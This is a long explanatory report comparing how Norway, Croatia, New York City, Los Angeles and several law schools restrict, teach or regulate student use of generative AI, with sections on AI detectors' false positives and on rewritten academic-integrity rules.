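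The directorate (Utdanningsdirektoratet) had already advised schools in 2024 to shield the youngest students, but *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* left the municipalities and counties that run schools to consider whether offering AI was appropriate. The 2026 policy is much clearer for grades 1 to 7, although municipalities and counties still have to carry it out. In August, for example, Nordtun asked municipalities and schools to use their own rules of conduct to ban AI glasses, which can film other students.

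New York controls much of its schools' software, so it can enforce its ban more directly than Norway's government can enforce its recommendations.

### Norway's reasons

Støre said research showed that uncritical use of generative AI made students more likely to skip important steps in learning. For instance, a nine-year-old writing about her summer holiday has to find the words and put them in order, and a chatbot can do both for her. The Turkish maths trial supports this concern for teenagers, but there is little direct evidence for nine-year-olds.

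Nordtun argued that the youngest students lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-control to use AI well, and that they need good relationships with their teachers and classmates. She also said Norway must not repeat its mistake of uncritically giving young children digital devices in school. Støre blamed previous governments for giving digital media too much weight, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*.

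Falling test scores made the government's case more urgent. One in four Norwegian students reads below what the OECD considers the minimum for further education and work. In June, Norway's auditor general found that almost a third of students finish compulsory school with weak reading and maths skills. Nordtun admitted that neither earlier governments nor her own had done enough about this, according to Digi.no's *Regjeringen innrømmer negativ trend for skolen*.

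AI can't have caused the decline in international test scores that the government cited in June. The latest results available then were from PISA in 2022 and PIRLS, a reading test for younger children, in 2021, and students took both tests before ChatGPT came out. The scores are a reason to protect time for reading and writing, but they don't show that removing chatbots would reverse the decline.

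The AI recommendations are part of a wider government response. Norway banned smartphones from schools in 2024 and gave teachers more power to enforce discipline, according to South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026). In June, Støre also proposed a law to guarantee printed teaching materials in schools up to tenth grade. He wanted municipalities to give physical books a higher priority, according to Elster (2026) in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*. If parliament passes the law, the guarantee of printed materials will have more legal force than the AI recommendations.

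### What Norwegian schools were already doing

AI was common in Norwegian schools before the announcement. In a 2025 survey, 65% of primary school leaders and 89% of lower secondary school leaders said their students used it. Marti and colleagues report that, in the same survey series, only 25% of schools for grades 1 to 10 had a plan for using AI in teaching, compared with 52% of upper secondary schools.

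For their own study, Marti and colleagues interviewed 27 head teachers from different parts of the country. That is too few to represent all Norwegian schools, but the interviews give a better idea of what happens in class. AI was in use at every school, including some whose heads had first said it wasn't. Teachers used it to write exercises and to adapt texts to different reading levels. Students used it to get feedback on their writing, test themselves and translate, most often with Copilot.

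Most of the heads were optimistic. They thought AI could help teachers adapt lessons to individual students, including those with dyslexia or ADHD and those still learning Norwegian. Several thought schools couldn't realistically do without it for long. But they also worried that students would take shortcuts, and that strong students would learn to use AI well while struggling students fell further behind.

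The interviews also suggest that the policy for grades 8 to 10 will be hard to carry out. Teachers are supposed to be competent before their students get access, but training often depended on a few enthusiastic colleagues, and few schools taught students about AI systematically. The government has asked the directorate to define what teachers need to know. Until it does, each school has to judge whether its teachers are ready.

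### Reactions in Norway

The head of Utdanningsforbundet, another teachers' union, welcomed clearer national guidelines but called removing AI access for every primary school student "very intrusive". He said people still needed to discuss when children should start learning about AI.

Ola Svenneby of the opposition Conservatives called the government's announcement "surprisingly passive" because parliament had already voted in May for age-adapted guidelines, which his party had proposed. He is right that the idea wasn't new, but parliament had not specified which grades should go without AI.

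Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how schools have applied the recommendations since August. Norway's PISA results, released in September, showed weaker reading among 15-year-olds, but those students took the test in 2025. Teachers interviewed in *Pisa-nedturen* (Bucher, 2026) called for more reading at home, which is outside the scope of school AI policies.

### Croatia's AI course

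Croatia's course is called "Artificial Intelligence: From Concept to Application". Students in grades 5 to 8 can take it as an extracurricular activity, and secondary students can take it as an elective. The course is part of BrAIn, a €16 million project that runs until 2029 with European Union funding. CARNET, the public agency that provides computer networks and digital services to Croatian schools, leads the project.

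The course emphasises critical thinking, ethics, recognising bias and responsible behaviour online, according to the Council of the European Union's *Navigating the AI Era* (2026), a note Croatia wrote for other EU governments. In the secondary school pilot, students practised using AI tools and made digital content. They also learned about plagiarism, crediting authors, cyberbullying and the effects of technology on their emotional wellbeing.

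In a lesson on bias, a class might ask an image generator for twenty pictures of engineers and twenty of nurses, then count the men and women in each set. The students would then discuss why the results are lopsided and what data the generator might have been trained on. They would be using AI to understand the generator rather than to get pictures for a school project.

Teachers decide which parts of the course to teach, in what order and in how much depth. CARNET's *Extended editions of the curriculum “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) describes the curriculum as "neither an obligation nor a limitation". Teachers of any subject may offer it, but most who offer it teach IT, maths or vocational subjects. This flexibility makes it easier for a school to start offering the course, but two students who take it may learn quite different things.

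The course is still small. In February 2026 it had 5,455 students in 147 primary and 93 secondary schools, according to HINA's *AI to be introduced as elective subject* (2026). That is about 23 students per school, or roughly one class. Croatia's note from May gives the same total of 240 schools, but nearly 5,200 students and more than 400 teachers.

### What the pilot found

Croatian schools piloted the course in 2024-25. The most detailed public results come from vocational schools, where 68 teachers and 1,018 students in 53 schools took part. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, summarised two surveys:

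- Three-quarters of the teachers reported high or exceptional student interest, and more than 90% planned to teach the course again.
- Most of the 135 students surveyed, from 16 schools, thought the course was useful for their future work, their digital skills or their creativity. They liked the practical work, the relaxed atmosphere and the discussions about ethics.

Some students couldn't see what AI had to do with their trade, and some worried that it would take people's jobs. Teachers wanted more training and more examples of good lessons.

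These results show that the course was popular with participants, but students had chosen it, so they were probably more interested in AI than their classmates. Cedefop reports no test of what they learned. A better evaluation would give the same chatbot answer to students who took the course and a similar group who didn't, then compare how many of its mistakes each group found.

The project also ran "action research", in which 28 teachers tried out the curriculum and suggested changes. CARNET used their comments in a longer second edition in April 2026. The new edition revised the content and goals and added an overview of AI tools for teachers, with a warning that the list was not an official endorsement.

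### Whether the extension happened

In February, Croatia's education ministry said the course would cover every year of secondary school from autumn 2026. In a later note, Croatia promised "full coverage of secondary schools", which could suggest that every school would teach the course. CARNET, however, planned only to make materials available for each grade from the fifth to the end of secondary school, and teachers could choose whether to use them.

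By April, CARNET had turned the old course for the second and third years of secondary school into one for the first and second years, and was still writing the course for the third and fourth years. There appear to be no published figures for this school year, so it is unclear whether CARNET finished the new course on time or how many schools have adopted it.

CroAI, Croatia's AI industry association, supports the course but sees a risk in leaving so much to schools. Its director, Lorena Barić, told HINA that differences in equipment and teacher training could create an "AI gap" between students. CroAI is a partner in BrAIn, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the project's weaknesses. An optional course is especially likely to create this gap, because students can't choose it if nobody at their school teaches it.

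### The three policies by age

The table compares what students can do at about the same age. It leaves out exceptions for students with disabilities and language learners.

| Age | New York City | Norway | Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5 | No generative AI | Not covered, since the recommendations start in first grade | No AI course |
| 6-10 | No generative AI | Generally no access to AI | No AI course |
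| 11-12 | No generative AI | Generally no access to AI | Optional extracurricular course |
| 13-14, in eighth grade | No generative AI | Gradual, cautious use with trained teachers | Optional extracurricular course |
| 14-16 | Compulsory literacy modules, with supervised use in career courses and pilots | Gradual, cautious use with trained teachers | Elective course |
| 16-18 | Same as ages 14-16 | Learning to use AI appropriately | Elective course, if the new materials are ready |

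New York's ban extends one grade further than Norway's recommendation against AI, because Norwegian eighth-graders may try AI if their teacher has the training.

The Croatian column shows which courses teach about AI, not whether students may use it in other subjects. Croatia's first official guidelines on classroom use, published in April 2026, call for human oversight and distinguish teacher-guided use from "unregulated automation". Croatia's summary of the guidelines mentions no minimum age, so an empty cell in the table does not mean Croatia bans AI for nine-year-olds.

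### Teaching about AI and learning with it

Teaching about AI makes AI the subject of the lesson, while learning with AI means using it to study something else, such as fractions or the French Revolution. The two can overlap, as in the lesson with the image generator, but neither requires the other. For example, sixth graders could learn something about AI without using it by checking a printed chatbot account of the Roman Republic for mistakes against a history book.

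Norway's policy allows such lessons. Nordtun said students must still learn about AI, even if they don't need to use it until they have mastered the basics. New York doesn't seem to forbid them either, but its short literacy modules begin in ninth grade. The Croatian course probably goes into more depth, but it reaches only about one class in each participating school, while New York's modules are compulsory.

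Croatia is also moving towards learning with AI. In May, it was in the final stage of testing a "virtual learning assistant" that will help students in many subjects, in Croatian, by text and voice. Students will need their parents' consent, and teachers will set the goals. This tool conflicts with Norway's approach far more than the AI course does. If Croatia offers it to ten-year-olds, it will be encouraging a use of AI that Norway advises against.

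Denmark's guidelines, published on 25 November 2026, separate learning about generative AI from using it. They advise that students learn about the technology from fourth to sixth grade but use it in class no earlier than seventh grade, and then only if it helps them learn the subject. As a rule, schools are advised to teach without it. Like Norway's recommendations, the guidelines are not a ban, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026).

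Some Danish children use AI for schoolwork before seventh grade. In a survey by Denmark's education ministry, 44% of sixth- and eighth-graders said they used it for schoolwork, in class or at home. Of those, 23% used it to get answers without doing the task themselves, or about one in ten of all students surveyed. A fifth-grade lesson on what chatbots get wrong might help students who do this at home.

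## How are rules on cheating with AI being rewritten?

Many schools and universities are replacing general warnings about plagiarism with rules on which uses of AI count as cheating. Some also make students write under supervision or explain their work aloud, because a teacher often can't tell from a finished essay who wrote it. New York City and Los Angeles have done little of this at the district level. Most of the new rules elsewhere came before September 2026, so the two districts' restrictions did not cause them.

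### What the two districts say about cheating

When New York City Public Schools released its draft guidance in March, it said the document included policies on academic integrity. But under "homework and academic integrity", officials wrote only that they were developing guidance "grounded in existing academic policies and research on effective practice", according to Remapping Debate. The guidance allowed students to use AI for research and creative projects but contained little else about how they could use it. Officials were still deciding whether to allow AI for homework or the use of personal chatbot accounts, Brooklyn Eagle reported.

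Miatheresa Pate, the district's chief academic officer, said at a media briefing on 2 April that students could, for example, use AI to brainstorm topics, get feedback on drafts and ask questions about complex ideas, but that it should not replace their thinking. Parents and teachers told Epicenter NYC, a local news site, that they were frustrated because the written guidance was mostly about staff.

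The September policy did not fill this gap. The page introduced by Samuels has no section on cheating and mentions homework only to rule it out for one pilot, Edia. The ban covers software that schools use with students, so it doesn't address a seventh-grader who has ChatGPT write her book report at home. Ordinary plagiarism rules presumably apply to her. It is less clear whether a tenth-grader may ask a chatbot to comment on her draft. Pate described that use as acceptable in April, but the current policy neither allows nor forbids it.

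New York's rules for staff also limit how teachers can investigate suspected cheating. Staff may not use AI for grading or enter students' personal information into unapproved AI tools. A teacher who pasted a named student's essay into a free AI detector would probably break the privacy rule, and lowering the grade because of the result would arguably break the grading rule too.

Los Angeles has a written rule, but it dates from October 2023, when teenagers could still use AI. Under LAUSD's responsible use policy, students promise to cite AI as they would any other source. Penalties for misuse range from restricted access to suspension or expulsion, although the district says it will try to fit the punishment to the violation.

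That rule is hard to apply alongside the current block. A tenth-grader who cites Claude in an essay written on a school laptop is admitting that she got past the filter. If she used her own laptop and a personal account, the policy may not cover her, because it applies to district equipment, accounts and networks. Her teacher would have to decide whether using a chatbot is acceptable if she cites it.

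The block won't stop every kind of cheating in class either. At King Drew Medical Magnet High School in Los Angeles, teachers became suspicious when students with poor grades suddenly got As on a test. The students had scanned the questions with Google Lens, an image search tool built into the Chrome browser, according to Korea Daily's *AI Cheating Hits LA Schools as Educators Scramble to Respond*. Jennifer Kim, another teacher in the district, told the newspaper she now gives quizzes on paper whenever she can.

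Blume and Gecker (2025), in *In age of AI cheating, how do teachers draw the line?*, raised a harder case, in which a teacher forbids AI for a research assignment but a student's ordinary web search brings up an AI explanation she didn't ask for. Los Angeles largely removed this problem from district devices in November by hiding Google's summaries, but students searching at home still face it.

### Why detectors can't settle the question

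AI detectors are programs that estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Developers usually train them on large numbers of passages written by people and by AI. One common clue is how predictable the wording is, because chatbots tend to choose likelier words than people do. But a ninth-grader can easily write a predictable sentence too, such as "The Roman Empire had a major impact on the modern world".

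Detectors are therefore especially likely to wrongly flag writers with a limited vocabulary. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but there is no single current error rate, because accuracy depends on the detector, the chatbot, the length of the text and how much the student has edited it.

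Even a low error rate causes trouble in a large school system. When Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many schools use, launched its AI detector in 2023, it said the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Suppose a district checks 10,000 essays, each by a different student, with a detector that flags 1% of honest essays and catches 85% of AI-written ones.

| AI-written essays among the 10,000 | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flagged essays |
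|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 85 | 99 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 90 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 50 | 1% |

If nobody cheated, the detector would still flag 100 students. If one essay in ten was AI-written, about one flagged student in ten would be innocent, and the detector would miss 150 AI-written essays. A teacher doesn't know what share of her class's essays are AI-written, so she can't tell how likely a flagged student is to be innocent.

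Teachers who rely on their own judgement can make the same mistake. Michael Dowd, who teaches history at Midwood High School in Brooklyn, looks for semicolons, em-dashes and words such as "tapestry" and "delve" in his ninth-graders' work. He had tried detection software and found it unreliable, according to *NYC teachers, seeing spike in students cheating, anxiously await AI policy*. Students also use software to disguise copied text. His list may well catch some of these students, but it would also cast suspicion on a student who has just learned to use semicolons.

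On 25 June 2026, the California Department of Education published a *Model Policy* that Los Angeles and other school districts in the state can choose to adopt. It treats AI-generated work as plagiarism if the student doesn't clearly disclose it, but advises schools never to punish a student or lower a grade based on detection software alone. Under the policy, teachers should also consider how the student has engaged with the work, assess the student in another way and look for evidence of who wrote it. Families should know in advance how a student can rebut an accusation.

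### A court case in Massachusetts

A dispute at Hingham High School, near Boston, gives examples of that other evidence. Two students in an advanced history class used AI on a script for a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin flagged the script, and the teacher checked the document's revision history. One of the students had spent about 52 minutes on it, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. The script also cited books that did not exist.

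The school gave that student failing marks on parts of the project and a Saturday detention. His parents sued, arguing that the student handbook had no rule against AI, and asked the court to order a better grade while the case continued. A federal judge refused in November 2024, in *Harris v. Adams*. He found that the parents were unlikely to win because school officials could reasonably conclude that the student had copied AI text and presented it as his own. The school had also explained its expectations on AI and academic honesty to students.

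The decision suggests that a school can punish obvious copying even if its handbook doesn't mention AI. But it was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it. The evidence was also unusually strong. A student accused only because of a detector's score would have a much better case.

Some districts have added AI to their cheating rules. In New York State, the City School District of Albany's *Code of Conduct* lists plagiarism "with or without the use of artificial intelligence" as academic dishonesty. One school board's policy, *Academic Honesty* (2024, revised February 2026), prohibits "using artificial intelligence platforms in place of one's own work". Both rules clearly cover an essay written by a chatbot, but they are less clear about whether a student may ask a chatbot for an outline.

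### Permission for each assignment

A more precise approach is to set rules for each assignment. California's template lets teachers decide when and how students may use AI on each one, as long as they explain their reasons to students and families. A biology teacher could allow students to use a chatbot to quiz themselves on cell division but forbid it for the lab report.

The *Undergraduate AI Policy* at Yeshiva University in New York gives each assignment a permission level. The lowest level, UG 0, applies if the teacher hasn't stated one. Brainstorming, outlining, translating and summarising a reading with AI all count as AI use. At any higher level, students must submit a written statement of which tools they used and how. Hiding AI use breaks the rules even if the use was allowed.

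The default matters because teachers forget to write instructions. Without a default, a student given no instructions could reasonably assume that AI is allowed in one class and banned in the next. Disclosure does little about students who hide their AI use, but it helps teachers give useful feedback to those who admit it.

Jenn Choi, a special education advocate in New York, puts more weight on openness than on punishment. She told Epicenter NYC about a first-grader with illegible handwriting who types "snake" one letter at a time with help from AI-assisted word prediction. A rule against AI "editing" could prohibit this unless it included an exception. Choi also thought that if teachers find out why a student used AI, such as a lack of skill or time, they can address that problem.

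### Berkeley Law's rule

The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, announced one of the strictest university policies on AI on 21 May 2026. It took effect that summer and, according to California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026), applies to 1,120 students. Students may not use AI in any exam or for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing any work submitted for credit".

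LawNext's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) quotes examples from Berkeley Law's AI policy, which calls asking a chatbot to brainstorm a thesis "prohibited conceptualizing" and having it correct grammar "prohibited editing". Students may not upload course materials to AI systems. They may use AI in research only to identify sources, which they must check. If a paper cites a case that doesn't exist, the school will presume the student broke the rule.

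This is a default that instructors can replace with a different written rule, and students must then disclose any AI use that rule allows. ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students* says professors can "seek exemptions", but Chris Hoofnagle, the professor who proposed the policy, says they don't need the dean's approval or a justification. Students may still use AI to prepare for class or tutor themselves, and Berkeley offers courses on using AI in legal work.

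Hoofnagle explained the reasons for the rule in an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026). He said misconduct cases had risen, and the school's earlier policy, which allowed brainstorming and grammar correction, had become a "get out of jail free" card. Students accused of plagiarism said they had only corrected their grammar, when the correction had changed the paper. AI could also now write a graduate-level research paper in minutes. He compared the rule to keeping calculators from second-graders until they know the basics.

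*AI Ban at Berkeley Law* (UCLA Faculty Association, 2026) quotes the dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, as saying, "we want to be grading the students' work".

Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, called the policy "awful". He argued that it regulates the tool instead of the kind of thinking students hand over to it, and that students will fear the prohibition even if instructors can lift it. Bob Ambrogi, who writes LawNext, objected that law school is the safest place to learn to catch AI's mistakes, because an invented citation there harms a student's grade rather than a client's case. He suggested asking students to correct a deliberately flawed AI-written brief.

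A Berkeley instructor can set that assignment by opting out of the default, so the policy allows what Ambrogi wants but leaves the choice to individual instructors. Chandler's first point is harder to answer, as a comparison with Chicago shows.

### Other law schools

The University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Policy on Generative AI* (2023), revised this autumn, bars students from using AI in any way that would be plagiarism if the AI were a person whose work they used without credit. Asking a chatbot to suggest paper topics isn't plagiarism, because asking a professor isn't. But students may not have a chatbot write two pages for them, even if they credit it in a footnote, since having a friend write those pages would be plagiarism.

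Columbia Law School adopted a new default AI rule on 1 August 2026. The table compares the three schools' default rules, which apply unless an instructor sets a different one. Its Columbia entry is based on the law school's *AI Policy*.

| Use of AI | Berkeley | Columbia | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a paper topic | Prohibited | Students may test ideas with AI but must originate the content | Allowed |
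| Correcting grammar | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarising cases for research | Prohibited | Allowed, if the student checks them | Allowed, but not copied or paraphrased into the paper |
| Writing part of a paper | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Answering an exam question | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

All three forbid AI-written papers and exam answers but differ on AI help along the way. Columbia's previous policy barred AI from any part of drafting graded work, according to Bloomberg Government's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, so Columbia loosened its rules in the same summer that Berkeley tightened its own. Columbia now requires students to disclose any AI that contributes to their work and to be able to defend every point in it.

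Other law schools have made AI training compulsory. UC Law SF (2026), a public law school in San Francisco, will require all students from the class of 2029 onwards to take a six-session lab. They will learn to check AI's output, protect clients' confidential information and decide which tasks not to give it. The school chose not to make the lab an elective because it would mostly attract students already interested in technology. Croatia's optional course has the same weakness.

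Case Western Reserve University, in Ohio, has a compulsory AI certification, and the law schools at Mississippi College and Quinnipiac have followed it. Texas planned to give all its law students licences for leading AI systems this autumn and to build AI into required courses.

These schools' approaches are closer to Berkeley's than they first appear. UC Law SF holds its lab in the second year so that students first learn legal reasoning, research and writing, and Hoofnagle accepts that law firms expect graduates who can use AI. New York City similarly bans AI for younger children and teaches it in high school, but none of these law schools seems to have taken the idea from a school district. Chicago revised its default rule around the time of the districts' announcements, but the text doesn't mention them.

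### Forbidding AI or changing the work

A ban makes it clear to students that they are supposed to do the thinking. Its main weakness is enforcement, which Hoofnagle himself calls a "Sisyphean task". He says the school "obviously can't ban search", even though legal databases and search engines now produce AI summaries. If teachers can't catch most violations, students who obey the rule may get lower marks than those who ignore it.

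Berkeley has responded partly by moving a number of take-home exams into supervised rooms, on computers that block other software. Supervision removes the need for AI detectors. LawNext reported that Princeton recently began requiring it at all in-person exams for the first time in 133 years, partly because of AI.

The University of Chicago Law School has gone furthest in redesigning its teaching. Its strategy, adopted on 9 July 2026, aims to make coursework hard to hand over to AI rather than try to ban the technology. First-year students will not use laptops, tablets or phones in their core classes this year, with a few exceptions, and will take exams in class without internet access. In legal writing, they first write without AI and then use it to research and revise, and instructors review the work from both stages.

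Long papers were harder to redesign. The school considered supervised writing, but concluded that students would lose the experience of working independently on one problem for days or weeks. It kept the long research paper, but each student must now answer the professor's questions about the paper's reasoning in person after handing in a full draft. A student who let a chatbot build the argument may struggle to explain why it works. She could still pass by studying the argument carefully, but she would then have learned it.

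This would take much more time in a high school. If a teacher has five classes of 30 students and spends ten minutes questioning each student about one essay, she needs 25 hours. That would fill all her 45-minute lessons for almost seven school days. She could instead question a few students chosen at random, which would still give everyone a reason to understand their own essay. But some students who know the material will freeze when questioned aloud, and those still learning English may explain it badly.

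Writing in class is cheaper and, if students use paper, fits both districts' screen limits, but it takes time from other teaching. Remapping Debate argued in March that moving homework and research projects into school would make 45-minute lessons unworkable and force New York to rebuild its timetables. Students would also get less practice at planning long pieces of work alone.

A seventh-grader learning to write a paragraph loses little by writing on paper under supervision, which also makes an AI ban easy to enforce. The choice is harder for a twelfth-grader's research project, which takes weeks of work outside class. For those projects, setting a rule for each assignment and talking briefly with the student about the finished work would give a teacher better evidence than an AI detector, but neither New York nor Los Angeles has yet told its high schools to do this.
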